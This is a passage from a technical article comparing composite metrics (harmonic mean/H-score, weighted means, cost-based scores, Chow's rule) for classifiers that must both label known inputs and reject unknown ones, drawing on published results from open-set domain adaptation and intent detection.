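System A has a URR of 0.50 and a CCR of 0.90. That CCR is above the 0.880 it needs to match B's arithmetic mean, but too low to match B's geometric mean. Even a perfect CCR would not let A match B's harmonic mean, because the harmonic mean cannot exceed 2*m*/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the lower rate. When the lower rate is 0.50, that limit is 0.667, while the arithmetic mean can reach 0.75.

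Because the harmonic rate of exchange depends on *a*/*b*, a harder test can change the ranking even if it affects every system in the same proportion. Suppose the unknown inputs are made more difficult and every URR halves. B now has rates of 0.70 and 0.34, and C has 0.50 and 0.475. The harmonic mean of B falls to 0.458 and that of C to 0.487, so C overtakes B. B's URR is now about half its other rate, so the harmonic mean gives it more weight than before. The geometric mean keeps B marginally ahead, since halving one rate for every system multiplies every score by the same factor. This is an advantage when the difficulty of the unknown inputs is arbitrary, as it usually is in a benchmark.

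### Systems that refuse everything or refuse at random

A composite score needs a floor, the score a system can get without distinguishing known inputs from unknown ones. A system that refuses every input has a CCR of 0 and a URR of 1, so the arithmetic mean of the two is 0.5, while the geometric mean, harmonic mean and minimum are all 0. A system that never refuses and has a closed-set accuracy, A₀, of 0.8 gets an arithmetic mean of 0.4, and the other three scores are again 0.

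Refusing at random is harder to rule out. Suppose the system ignores its confidence and refuses each input with probability *r*. It then refuses a share *r* of the unknown inputs and answers a share 1 − *r* of the known ones, of which it labels A₀ correctly:

CCR = A₀(1 − *r*), URR = *r*

To find the best harmonic mean that this system can reach, it's easier to minimize the sum of the reciprocals, 1/(A₀(1 − *r*)) + 1/*r*. The sum is lowest when *r* = √A₀ · (1 − *r*), which gives *r* = √A₀/(1 + √A₀). Putting this value back into the harmonic mean gives

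best harmonic mean from random refusal = 2A₀/(1 + √A₀)²

If a classifier with accuracy A₀ = 0.8 refuses inputs at random, its harmonic mean reaches a maximum of 0.446 when it refuses 47% of them. With a perfect classifier, the maximum would be 0.5. Refusing each input with probability 1/2 scores nearly as well and has a simpler formula, A₀/(1 + A₀), which gives 0.444 for A₀ = 0.8. The best random policies score 0.447 under the geometric mean and 0.444 under the minimum. Under the arithmetic mean, the best random policy is to refuse everything, which scores 0.5.

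A harmonic mean of 0.45 may therefore reflect no ability to recognize unknown inputs. Some published scores are lower. *Universal Domain Adaptation for Robust Handling of Distributional Shifts in NLP* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) tests adaptation methods on text. In one task, systems that had learned to sort news headlines from 2012 by topic had to sort headlines from 2013, including some on topics absent from training. Over four runs, OVANet averaged 65.1% on known topics and 24.9% on unknown ones, with a harmonic mean of 35.6%.

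OVANet's closed-set accuracy on this task must have been at least 65.1%, because refusing an input can never add a correct label. If a system with that accuracy had accepted or rejected each headline by coin toss, its harmonic mean would have been 39.4%. OVANet scored lower than that, and a reader would see no sign of this in a results table. Its confidence may still have been useful. It accepted three quarters of the unknown headlines, so a stricter threshold might have done much better.

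### From zero-shot learning to the H-score

The harmonic mean came to this field from generalized zero-shot learning, where the two groups are "seen" classes, which have training pictures, and "unseen" classes, which do not. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), a large comparison of methods by Xian and colleagues, took the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two groups. The paper rejected the arithmetic mean because very high accuracy on seen classes can dominate that average, and the aim is to do well on both groups.

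The paper's results support this choice. On the small aPY dataset, the method CONSE correctly labelled 91.2% of pictures from seen classes and 0.0% of those from unseen classes. Its arithmetic mean, 45.6%, is the highest of the 14 entries in the table, although it failed completely at recognizing unseen classes, the task the field is named for. Its harmonic mean is 0. CMT* has the highest harmonic mean, 19.0%, with 74.2% on seen classes and 10.9% on unseen ones.

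*Using Fictitious Class Representations to Boost Discriminative Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) likens the harmonic mean to averaging by class, since it is supposed to stop one group from dominating the total.

The harmonic mean also has a drawback. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) observes that it closely follows accuracy on unseen classes and rises sharply after calibration, which shifts predictions from seen to unseen classes. Both effects occur because the harmonic mean is close to 2*b* when *b* is much smaller than *a*, so *a* hardly matters. CMT*, for example, scores 19.0% with a *b* of 10.9%. In this range, a method can gain far more from shifting its predictions than from improving recognition. Similarly, a classifier with a badly placed threshold can gain far more from moving the threshold.

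In open-set domain adaptation, the harmonic mean replaced a score called OS. *Self-Paced Learning for Open-Set Domain Adaptation* (2023) defines OS as accuracy averaged over classes, with all unknown inputs treated as one extra class. In *On the Effectiveness of Image Rotation for Open Set Domain Adaptation*, Bucci, Loghmani and Tommasi (2020) objected that the unknown class counts for less as the number of known classes grows. They proposed HOS, the harmonic mean of the average accuracy on known classes and the accuracy on the unknown class.

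*Recall and Refine* treats 25 Office-Home classes as known, so the unknown class would have a weight of 1/26 in OS. On the art-to-clip-art task, STA would then lead OVANet by almost 16 points, 59.9% to 44.1%. The arithmetic mean of known-class accuracy and the unknown rejection rate puts OVANet ahead by about four points, while the harmonic mean puts STA ahead by about two.

The name H-score is now more common than HOS, and the formula is the same. Papers disagree about who introduced it. Kim and colleagues credit Fu and colleagues, who published the adaptation method CMU in 2020. *OVANet* (2021) and *Tightening Classification Boundaries in Open Set Domain Adaptation through Unknown Exploitation* (Silva, Sebe and Almeida, 2023) cite Bucci and colleagues. Silva and colleagues add that overall accuracy depends heavily on class balance, and that nobody knows in advance how many unknown categories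 will appear.

These are good reasons to give the known and unknown groups one rate each, but they do not favor the harmonic mean. The plain average (*a* + *b*)/2 also gives the unknown group a fixed weight, however many known classes there are, and does not depend on the number of unknown inputs. The reason to prefer the harmonic mean is the argument from zero-shot learning that a high score should require both abilities.

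Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios*, use the H-score because it emphasizes balance more than a weighted average does. They note that for a fixed sum of the two rates, the score is highest when the rates are closest. They also report closed-set accuracy and a score based on the OSCR curve, since a threshold set by hand may not suit a new domain. These measures ranked methods differently on a benchmark with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A method called SWAD had the lowest average H-score of twelve methods, 71.6%, but the fourth-highest OSCR score, 82.2%.

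The H-score also needs a convention for tests without unknown inputs, which universal domain adaptation allows, because URR is then 0/0. According to *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models* (2023), the H-score reduces in this case to accuracy on known classes, though the formula itself doesn't imply this. If a tester instead counted rejection as perfect because the system accepted no unknown input, a CCR of 0.80 would give an H-score of 0.889. Anyone who averages H-scores over several tasks should check whether some of them contain no unknown inputs.

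### Objections from class-incremental learning

The most detailed criticism of the harmonic mean comes from a neighbouring field, few-shot class-incremental learning. A system in this field first learns a set of "base" classes from plenty of examples, then adds new classes in small batches with only a few examples of each. A common setup starts with 60 base classes and adds five classes at a time, with five pictures of each. Averaging accuracy over all classes gives most of the weight to the base classes, so an earlier paper proposed the harmonic mean of base-class and new-class accuracy. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) raise several objections to this measure in *Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning*. Their setting involves no refusal, but the objections concern the formula, so they apply equally to CCR and URR.

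They argue that the harmonic mean loses its physical meaning when applied to accuracies. It is the right way to average speeds over equal distances because the reciprocal of a speed is the time taken per kilometre, and times add up. But the reciprocals of CCR and URR also have a meaning. They are the average number of known inputs needed for each correct answer and of unknown inputs needed for each correct refusal. For System A, these are 1/0.90 = 1.11 and 1/0.50 = 2. Their average is 1.56, and its reciprocal is the harmonic mean, 0.643.

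However, few operators would need the average number of inputs per success, so the objection is largely fair. The arithmetic mean has a more natural meaning, since it is the share of inputs the system handles correctly when half are unknown. Someone who wants to predict performance should use an arithmetic mean, weighted to match the proportions of known and unknown inputs in the traffic. The harmonic mean can rank systems by how well they combine both abilities, but an H-score of 0.643 does not mean that the system handles 64.3% of inputs correctly.

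Tang and colleagues also object that equal gaps in accuracy do not produce equal gaps in the score. With a CCR of 0.80, raising URR from 0.10 to 0.15 increases the harmonic mean by 7.5 points, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 increases it by 2.8 points. They measure this with the slope of the harmonic mean with respect to *b*, 2*a*²/(*a* + *b*)², and say that it exceeds 1 when *a* + *b* is below 1.

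That condition is wrong, because the slope depends only on the ratio of the two rates. It exceeds 1 when *b* is less than about 0.414 times *a*. For example, the slope is 0.5 when both rates are 0.4 (a sum of 0.8), and 1.125 when *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3 (a sum of 1.2).

The underlying complaint is still correct, and it applies to every power mean except the arithmetic one. Whether it is a fault depends on the use. If every accepted unknown input does equal harm, a five-point gain in URR is equally valuable at any level, and only an arithmetic mean, weighted or not, reflects that. If both abilities are required, it makes sense for the weaker one to count for more. In either case, a five-point gain in H-score doesn't show how much better a system is, so readers should look at the differences in CCR and URR.

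Another objection to the harmonic mean is that it drops to zero if either rate is zero, which makes extreme cases hard to compare. Tang and colleagues imagine a "Lazy" system that keeps 85% accuracy on the base classes and never learns a new one. Its harmonic mean is 0 after the first batch of new classes, the same as for any other system that learned none of them.

The harmonic mean, written with reciprocals, also requires dividing by zero when either rate is 0. *OpenGCD* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines the score as 0 in that case. In its experiments on a set of small photographs, a classifier with no way to reject images labelled 98.1% of the known ones correctly and scored 0. The full system, which had the same accuracy when it had to answer every input, scored 83.0%. A score of 0 seems right for the first classifier if the test is whether a system can both classify known images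 and reject unknown ones, whereas the arithmetic mean would have given it 49%.

Tang and colleagues propose avoiding the collapse with generalized accuracy, a weighted arithmetic mean averaged over a range of weights for the base classes. It changes linearly with each accuracy and never drops to zero because of one failure. But although it is meant to reward learning new classes, it can rank the Lazy system above methods that learned something about them. In Tang and colleagues' results on a standard image benchmark, the Lazy system scores 49.9%, higher than five of the twelve earlier methods, even though those five had average accuracies of between 6% and 22% on the new classes. Much of its lead comes from the high accuracy it keeps on base classes.

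A score of zero hides the difference between a system with rates of 0.95 and 0 and one with rates of 0.20 and 0. Reporting both rates next to the score solves this. In a small test, the zero may also be an accident of sampling. Tang and colleagues also object to the symmetry of the harmonic mean, which gives both tasks equal weight even though one may matter more or be harder. Explicit weights, as in the F-beta score, can correct that.

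### Averaging over runs and domains

Researchers usually average results over several runs or domains. Whether they combine CCR and URR before or after this averaging doesn't affect an arithmetic mean, but it can change a harmonic mean. Suppose a system has a CCR of 0.9 and a URR of 0.3 in one domain, and 0.3 and 0.9 in another. Its harmonic mean is 0.45 in each domain, so its average score is 0.45. But its average CCR and average URR are both 0.6, and their harmonic mean is 0.6. Averaging the rates first gives a higher score because a high CCR in one domain offsets a low CCR in the other, and likewise for URR.

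The average of the harmonic means can never be higher than the harmonic mean of the averages. For two domains with rates (*a*₁, *b*₁) and (*a*₂, *b*₂), the difference is exactly

(*a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁)² / ((*a*₁ + *b*₁)(*a*₂ + *b*₂)(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *b*₁ + *b*₂))

The numerator is a square, so the difference is never negative. It is zero only if the ratio of CCR to URR is the same in both domains. In the example, the difference is 0.72²/(1.2 × 1.2 × 2.4) = 0.15. The rule also holds for more than two domains.

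Across runs of the same experiment, the average H-score usually differs little from the harmonic mean of the average rates. In their main task, Kim and colleagues report an average H-score of 35.64% for OVANet, while the harmonic mean of its average rates is 36.03%. For a method called UDALM, the two figures are 55.15% and 55.49%.

Between domains, the difference can be large enough to change the ranking. The next table uses results from *Mixture-of-Experts for Open Set Domain Adaptation* to compare STA with another method, DANCE, on six Office-Home tasks that start from art or clip art.

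| Average over six tasks | STA | DANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known classes | 75.8% | 55.9% |
| Accuracy on unknown classes | 52.7% | 70.7% |
| Average of the six harmonic means | **61.5%** | 60.8% |
| Harmonic mean of the two averages | 62.2% | **62.4%** |

STA was better on known classes than on unknown ones in all six tasks, so averaging its rates across tasks before combining them adds only 0.7 points to its score. DANCE's imbalance varied much more. It scored 80.7% on known classes and 68.9% on unknown ones from art to real-world photographs, but 39.7% and 86.7% from clip art to real-world photographs. Averaging its rates first removes part of that variation and adds 1.6 points, which puts it ahead of STA.

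Whether to compute the H-score before or after averaging depends on what the rows represent. If each domain is a separate deployment, such as a camera system at one hospital, the average of the H-scores is the better summary, because a site where the system refuses nearly everything gets no benefit from another site where it refuses too little. A cautious buyer might prefer the lowest H-score across all sites to any average. The same reasoning applies to repeated training runs, since a company will normally deploy the model from only one of them.

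If a single deployment receives a mix of inputs from all the domains, users experience the pooled rates, so it makes sense to average the rates across domains before computing the H-score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead average the H-scores of the four domains in their tables, and don't list the accuracies on known and unknown classes, so readers can't calculate the pooled figure. A table with both rates for every domain would allow either calculation.

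## Setting the weights from traffic and error costs

The means compared so far treat CCR and URR alike. An operator who can estimate how many unknown inputs will arrive and what each mistake costs can derive a composite score from the expected cost instead of choosing among these means. That score is an arithmetic mean of CCR and URR, often with very unequal weights.

### Expected cost per input

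Suppose that failing a known input costs *k*, whether the system refuses or mislabels it, and that accepting an unknown input costs *u*. Correct answers and correct refusals cost nothing. Let π be the prevalence, *a* the CCR and *b* the URR. The probability that a random input is a failed known one is (1 − π)(1 − *a*), and the probability that it is an accepted unknown one is π(1 − *b*). The expected cost per input is therefore

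E = (1 − π) · *k* · (1 − *a*) + π · *u* · (1 − *b*)

Multiplying out separates the part that depends on the system from the part that doesn't:

E = [(1 − π)*k* + π*u*] − [(1 − π)*k* · *a* + π*u* · *b*]

The first bracket is the same for every system, so the system with the lowest cost is the one with the largest second bracket. Dividing the second bracket by the first gives a weighted arithmetic mean:

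S = λ*a* + (1 − λ)*b*, with λ = (1 − π)*k* / ((1 − π)*k* + π*u*)

Ranking systems by S, highest first, is the same as ranking them by E, lowest first.

The ratio of the two weights is often easier to use than λ itself:

*w* = (1 − λ)/λ = π/(1 − π) × *u*/*k*

This is the odds that an input is unknown, multiplied by the cost ratio. It is also the number of points of CCR that one point of URR is worth. That number is the same for every system here, whereas under the harmonic mean it depends on the system.

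If both mistakes cost the same, λ is 1 − π and S is the share of all inputs that the system handles correctly. The plain average of CCR and URR is right only when *w* is 1. If 1% of inputs are unknown, *w* is 1 only when accepting an unknown input costs 99 times as much as mishandling a known one.

### Why system B never has the lowest cost

System A has a CCR of 0.90 and a URR of 0.50, B has 0.70 and 0.68, and C has 0.50 and 0.95. B's CCR is 20 points lower than A's and its URR is 18 points higher, so B has a lower expected cost than A only if *w* is above 0.20/0.18 = 1.11. B's CCR is 20 points higher than C's and its URR is 27 points lower, so B has a lower expected cost than C only if *w* is below 0.20/0.27 = 0.74. No value of *w* meets both conditions. At every prevalence and cost ratio, A or C therefore has a lower expected cost than B, although B has the highest harmonic mean of the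 three.

If an operator sends each input to A or C at random with equal probability, the combination has a CCR of 0.70 and a URR of 0.725. That matches B on known inputs and beats it by 4.5 points on unknown ones. If A gets 55% of the inputs, the rates are 0.72 and 0.7025, both better than B's. The expected cost of a random choice is a weighted average of A's and C's costs, so the cheaper system costs no more than that average. B can't beat the average, so it can't beat the cheaper system.

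This argument holds even if nobody deploys the coin. On a plot of URR against CCR, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and a weighted arithmetic mean never ranks such a point first.

The equal coin toss even has a higher harmonic mean than B, 0.712 versus 0.690. Someone who ranked systems by harmonic mean would prefer tossing a coin for each input to using any of the three systems alone.

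### The break-even cost

A scores higher than C when *w* is below 0.40/0.45 = 0.89, and lower when *w* is above that. Suppose 1% of 100,000 inputs are unknown. The next table gives the number of mistakes and the total cost at three cost ratios, with one failed known input as the unit of cost.

| System | Failed known inputs | Accepted unknown inputs | Cost if *u*/*k* = 20 | Cost if *u*/*k* = 88 | Cost if *u*/*k* = 200 |
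|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,900 | 500 | **19,900** | **53,900** | 109,900 |
| B | 29,700 | 320 | 36,100 | 57,860 | 93,700 |
| C | 49,500 | 50 | 50,500 | **53,900** | **59,500** |

C accepts 450 fewer unknown inputs than A but fails on 39,600 more known ones. C is better than A only if accepting one unknown input does more harm than failing on 39,600/450 = 88 known ones.

The bank from the first section might still prefer C if a wrong transfer costs several hundred times as much as asking a customer to rephrase, but the decision depends heavily on prevalence.

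| Prevalence of unknown inputs | C is cheaper than A if *u*/*k* is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 888 |
| 1% | 88 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 18% (the intent test set) | 4 |
| 50% | 0.89 |

Rough estimates are often enough. An operator who believes that 0.5% to 2% of inputs are unknown and that the cost ratio is between 5 and 20 gets a *w* of at most 0.41. That is well below 0.89, so A is the better choice throughout the range. If the range for *w* includes 0.89, better traffic data would be worth collecting.

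With very unequal weights, it's also worth comparing against two trivial systems, one that refuses every input and one that refuses none. At 1% prevalence, refusing everything costs 99,000 units, which is less than C's cost once an accepted unknown input costs more than 990 times as much as a failed known one. If A would label 92% of known inputs correctly without refusals, switching them off would let it label 1,980 more known inputs correctly but accept 500 more unknown ones. That lowers the total cost if the cost ratio is below about 4.

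### Separate costs for refusing and mislabelling

A refusal usually costs less than a wrong label. Let *m* be the share of known inputs that the system accepts and mislabels, *r* the share that it refuses, and *k*ₘ and *k*ᵣ the costs of each. The expected cost becomes

E = (1 − π)(*k*ₘ · *m* + *k*ᵣ · *r*) + π · *u* · (1 − *b*)

When the two costs are equal, this reduces to the earlier formula, because *m* + *r* = 1 − CCR. Otherwise, no composite of CCR and URR alone is enough to rank systems by cost.

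For example, the first classifier from the section on measuring accuracy mislabels 60 of every 1,000 known inputs and refuses 140, while the second mislabels 20 and refuses 210. Both have a URR of 0.70. The first has the higher CCR, 0.80 to 0.77, but the second is better if a wrong label is more than 70/40 = 1.75 times as bad as a refusal.

Separate costs for wrong labels and refusals can also change the break-even between A and C. In the extreme case, all of A's failures on known inputs are wrong labels and all of C's are refusals. If a wrong label costs as much as three refusals, then at 1% prevalence C has the lower total cost once accepting an unknown input costs as much as 44 refusals, rather than 88. If a wrong label costs more than five refusals, C has the lower total cost even if accepting unknown inputs does no harm.

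The costs also determine when a system should refuse. Chow's rule, published in 1970, covers known inputs. If a wrong label costs 1, a refusal costs *c*, and the most likely label is right with probability *p*, then answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should answer when *p* is above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through two classes with *c* = 0.2. The system answers "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and refuses in between.

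A correct answer can also have a cost, such as the price of processing a transaction. Let *w*ᵣ, *w*ₑ and *w*꜀ be the costs of a refusal, a wrong answer and a correct one. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the threshold as (*w*ᵣ − *w*꜀)/(*w*ₑ − *w*꜀), and the system should refuse when the probability of error exceeds it. With costs of 3, 11 and 1, the threshold is again 0.2. The paper adds that this rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real classifier has.

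Chow also showed how errors fall as refusals increase. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the drop in errors per additional refusal equals the rejection threshold. This is because the next inputs to refuse have an error probability equal to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, refusing another 100 inputs removes about 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones. Further refusals remove fewer errors each.

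### Adding unknown inputs to Chow's rule

Chow's rule assumes that every input belongs to one of the classes. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, extend it to traffic that includes unknown inputs. They minimize a weighted sum of *m*, *r* and 1 − *b*, the rates in the formula above, using weights that add up to 1 and already include prevalence.

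Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive an equivalent rule with prevalence written out. In the notation used here, the system should refuse an input *x* when

*k*ₘ · (1 − *p*(*x*)) + *u* · π/(1 − π) · *g*(*x*) > *k*ᵣ

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the chosen label is right if the input is known, and *g*(*x*) is the likelihood ratio, the density of unknown inputs at *x* divided by the density of known inputs there. The left side is the expected cost of answering and the right side is the cost of refusing, both divided by the density of known inputs at *x*. Without unknown inputs, the second term disappears and the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

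Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label, 0.2 for a refusal and 5 for accepting an unknown input, and the classifier assigns its label a probability of 0.95. Chow's rule would accept the input, because it computes the expected loss from accepting as 0.05, which is below the 0.2 for refusing.

| Prevalence | Likelihood ratio | Cost of answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 | Answer |
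| 1% | 4 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 | Refuse |
| 10% | 1 | 0.05 + 0.56 = 0.61 | Refuse |

Since *p*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) are separate quantities, one confidence value generally can't replace both. Narasimhan and colleagues give a simple case where the softmax baseline fails. If an input fits all the known classes equally well, its largest softmax value is 1 divided by the number of classes, however likely the input is to be unknown. The baseline therefore treats all such inputs alike, while the optimal rule refuses only those likely enough to be unknown.

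The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate because the developer may never have seen the unknown inputs. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that without assumptions about the distributions, no method can reliably learn the optimal rule from known inputs alone. The paper's method also uses an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown inputs, which an operator could collect from live traffic.

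Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the likelihood ratio with existing detection scores. They evaluated methods by the area under a curve of error cost against the share of inputs refused. In tests with 100 classes of small photographs, one of their three estimators always had the lowest cost. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, their best estimator did best on five of eight sets of unknown images but did worse than the softmax baseline on the other three, where the detection scores were not very effective.

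The paper's main experiments used equal numbers of known and unknown images and made accepting an unknown image three times as costly as accepting a mislabelled known one. If only 1% of inputs were unknown, the same weights on the two error rates would imply that accepting an unknown image was 297 times as costly. A reader with different traffic would have to recompute the results, though the appendix reports them for some other costs and proportions.

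Franc, Prusa and Paplham point out that operators may struggle to set costs because the costs are often in different units. A hospital can't easily express a missed disease in minutes of a specialist's time. They instead set limits on the rates and minimize the error rate among accepted known inputs. One version requires the system to accept at least a given share of known inputs and at most a given share of unknown ones, so it doesn't involve prevalence. Another replaces the second limit with a minimum share of known inputs among everything accepted, which depends on prevalence.

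They illustrate the first version on synthetic data, requiring each method to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones. Two methods with a single confidence score had error rates of 15.7% and 14.3% among accepted known inputs, and a third couldn't meet the limits. A method that combined two scores had an error rate of 13.3%. The limits still express a judgement about relative harm, but operators may find it easier to set them than to assign a weight to each type of mistake.

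### When a harmonic mean makes sense

The cost model does not justify an unweighted harmonic mean. The harmonic mean of the two rates equals a weighted arithmetic mean in which CCR has weight *b*/(*a* + *b*). This weight is 0.36 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.66 for C. Each system's lower rate gets more weight, so comparing systems this way does not correspond to any single mix of traffic and costs.

Not knowing the weights could be used to defend the harmonic mean, but it doesn't favour that mean specifically. *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models* gives this lack of knowledge as the reason for not using a weighted accuracy. Treating every λ from 0 to 1 as equally likely and averaging S over them gives the arithmetic mean, while seeking the best guarantee under the worst possible λ gives the minimum. The harmonic mean lies between the two and never exceeds twice the minimum, so it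 is a reasonable but arbitrary compromise.

Regret may be a better guide for a cautious buyer. It is the gap between the score of the chosen system and that of the best system under the same weights. If only URR turns out to matter, a buyer of A loses 0.45 compared with C. If only CCR matters, a buyer of C loses 0.40 compared with A. A buyer of B loses at most 0.27. B is therefore the safest single choice for someone who knows nothing about the weights, even though no weights make it the best choice. The coin toss is safer still, with a maximum regret of 0.225.

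A stronger defence of the harmonic mean is that value may fall steeply when one ability is weak. The cost formula counts the thousandth mistake of a given kind the same as the first, which is wrong if users abandon an assistant that misunderstands them too often, or if a review team can handle only a fixed number of complaints a day. Suppose a bank will withdraw its assistant if it fails more than 40% of known queries or accepts more than 40% of unknown ones. A exceeds the second limit and C exceeds the first, so only B is acceptable. In this case, a score that heavily penalizes the weaker rate reflects the bank's interests better than any weighted arithmetic mean. If the bank can state its limits, though, checking them directly is more accurate than using a harmonic mean.

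### Weighted harmonic means and F-beta

A harmonic mean can have unequal weights too. With weight λ on CCR, it is

H_λ = 1 / (λ/*a* + (1 − λ)/*b*)

The F-beta score from information retrieval has the same form. It normally combines precision and recall, but with CCR and URR in their places it becomes

F_β = (1 + β²)*ab* / (β²*a* + *b*)

This is the weighted harmonic mean with λ = 1/(1 + β²), so URR has β² times the weight of CCR. A β of 2 therefore gives URR four times the weight. People often describe this setting as making URR twice as important, where "twice" refers to the ratio of URR to CCR at which a small increase in either rate raises the score by the same amount.

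| System | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.776** | 0.643 | 0.549 |
| B | 0.696 | **0.690** | 0.684 |
| C | 0.552 | 0.655 | **0.805** |

B has the highest weighted harmonic mean only when URR has between about 37% and 58% of the weight. If 1% of inputs are unknown and the cost ratio is 20, *w* is about 0.2 and URR has 17% of the weight. A then has the highest score under both the weighted harmonic mean and the weighted arithmetic mean. For these systems, choosing realistic weights matters more than choosing between the two means.

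Papers on intent detection often report an F1 score for out-of-scope queries, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for refusals. Unlike the H-score, this F1 depends on the share of unknown inputs in the test, because precision does. A classifier that refuses 70% of unknown inputs and 14% of known ones has an F1 of 0.76 on a test with 1,000 of each. The same classifier has an F1 of 0.45 on a test with 100 unknown inputs and 1,000 known ones.

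### Weights that come from the size of the test set

A researcher who reports accuracy over all inputs together has chosen weights without naming them. For the test with 150 intents, *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) shows this by rewriting the joint accuracy as

(CCR + *r* · URR)/(1 + *r*)

where *r* is the number of unknown queries divided by the number of known ones. One point of URR is thus worth *r* points of CCR.

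*r* differs between the validation and test sets of the same dataset. The validation set, which researchers use for tuning, has 3,000 known queries and 100 unknown ones, so *r* is 0.033 and URR has 3% of the weight. The test set has 4,500 known queries and 1,000 unknown ones, so *r* is 0.222 and URR has 18%.

Larson and colleagues report the two rates separately, so the weighting doesn't directly affect their published comparison. But they chose each system's threshold by its accuracy on the validation set, counting "out of scope" as one more intent. The 2020 paper argues that this joint accuracy gives too little weight to catching unknown queries. It instead uses the threshold that maximizes the sum of the two rates, which weights them equally.

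The paper then compares its classifier, based on a language network called RoBERTa, with Larson and colleagues' BERT. The RoBERTa classifier scored 92.9% on known queries and caught 90.2% of unknown ones, while BERT scored 96.2% and 52.3%. Some of the difference may come from the networks rather than how the researchers set the threshold. Still, the two results show how the choice of weights affects the ranking.

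| Weighting | Points of CCR per point of URR | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set proportions | 0.033 | **94.8%** | 92.8% |
| Test set proportions | 0.222 | 88.2% | **92.4%** |
| Equal weights | 1 | 74.3% | **91.6%** |

On the test set, RoBERTa gets about 149 fewer known queries right and catches 379 more unknown ones. In a set with the validation proportions, it would get 99 fewer known queries right and catch only 38 more unknown ones. The ranking changes at *r* = 3.3/37.9 = 0.087, which corresponds to 8% of queries being unknown if both mistakes are equally bad.

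Neither side's weighting is correct for every assistant. Larson and colleagues consider accepting an unknown query the worse mistake, so a threshold that treats both mistakes as equal, on a set with 3% unknown queries, fits their view poorly. Weighting the two rates equally isn't neutral either, because in traffic with the validation proportions, one accepted unknown query then counts as much as 30 failed known ones. An operator can choose between the two results in the table without settling the dispute. With 1% unknown queries, the RoBERTa result is better if accepting one unknown query is worse than failing about nine known ones.

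Researchers still use joint accuracy. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, report it for tests with a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents known. If each intent has the same number of queries, about three quarters of the queries are unknown when only a quarter of the intents are known, so joint accuracy depends mainly on refusing unknown queries. When three quarters of the intents are known, it depends mainly on labelling known queries correctly.

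Their own method is strong at refusing and weaker at labelling. Its F1 for unknown queries was the best of eight methods in both cases. On the 150-intent dataset, its joint accuracy was also the best, at 90.5%, when a quarter of the intents were known. When three quarters were known, it ranked sixth, at 79.8%. The number of classes also changes, so the weights don't explain all of the drop. But the first result alone would mislead a reader about how the method might do in traffic that mostly matches known intents.

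### Whether the H-score depends on the ratio of known to unknown inputs

For a system whose predictions are fixed, the H-score does not depend on the ratio of known to unknown samples, although Deng and Jia claim in *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models* that this ratio significantly biases it. Each rate is computed within its own group, so doubling the number of unknown inputs, in the same proportions of each kind, also doubles the number refused and leaves URR unchanged. A system with a CCR of 0.80 and a URR of 0.70 has an H-score of 0.747 whether unknown inputs make up 10% or 50% of the test, but its joint accuracy is 0.79 at 10% and 0.75 at 50%.

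The ratio does affect how precise the score is. A URR of 0.70 has a standard error of about ten points with 20 unknown inputs and about one point with 2,000. Random errors in URR also lower the harmonic mean on average, though only by about 0.4 points with 20 unknown inputs, because a drop in URR reduces the mean by more than an equal rise increases it.

The claim is more plausible for methods that adapt to their test data. In universal domain adaptation, the system may train on unlabelled inputs from the new domain, as DANCE, OVANet and UniOT do. DANCE, for example, groups similar inputs and pushes each one towards the known classes or away from them. If the proportion of unknown inputs changes, so does the training data, and the resulting system may have different rates. The study's simplest baseline trains only on the original domain and uses a fixed threshold, so the mix of inputs in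 the new domain can't affect its predictions.

In such cases, the score's dependence on the ratio of known to unknown inputs comes from the method, not the formula. Deng and Jia propose replacing the H-score with the universal classification rate (UCR), the area under the OSCR curve, and describe it as free of both threshold and ratio. UCR does remove the threshold, but it depends on the ratio in the same way as the H-score, because both rates on the curve are also shares within each group. Changing the ratio doesn't affect UCR if the predictions are fixed, but it can if the method adapts to the new domain. A researcher could measure this effect by adapting the same method to several mixes of inputs and testing every resulting system on one separate, fixed set.

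### A weighted score for choosing between trained models

Developers also use weighted scores to decide which version of a model to keep. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, tested one on models that must recognize new combinations of familiar properties. For instance, a model might have seen small cubes and blue objects in training but never a small blue cube. The score is

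validation score = ID accuracy + (OOD accuracy − 100)/10

with both accuracies in percent. Subtracting 100 lowers every model's score by the same ten points, so it doesn't affect the ranking. One point of OOD accuracy is worth a tenth of a point of ID accuracy, which gives it about 9% of the total weight. The researchers kept its weight low to avoid choosing undertrained models that happened to do well on new combinations but poorly on familiar ones.

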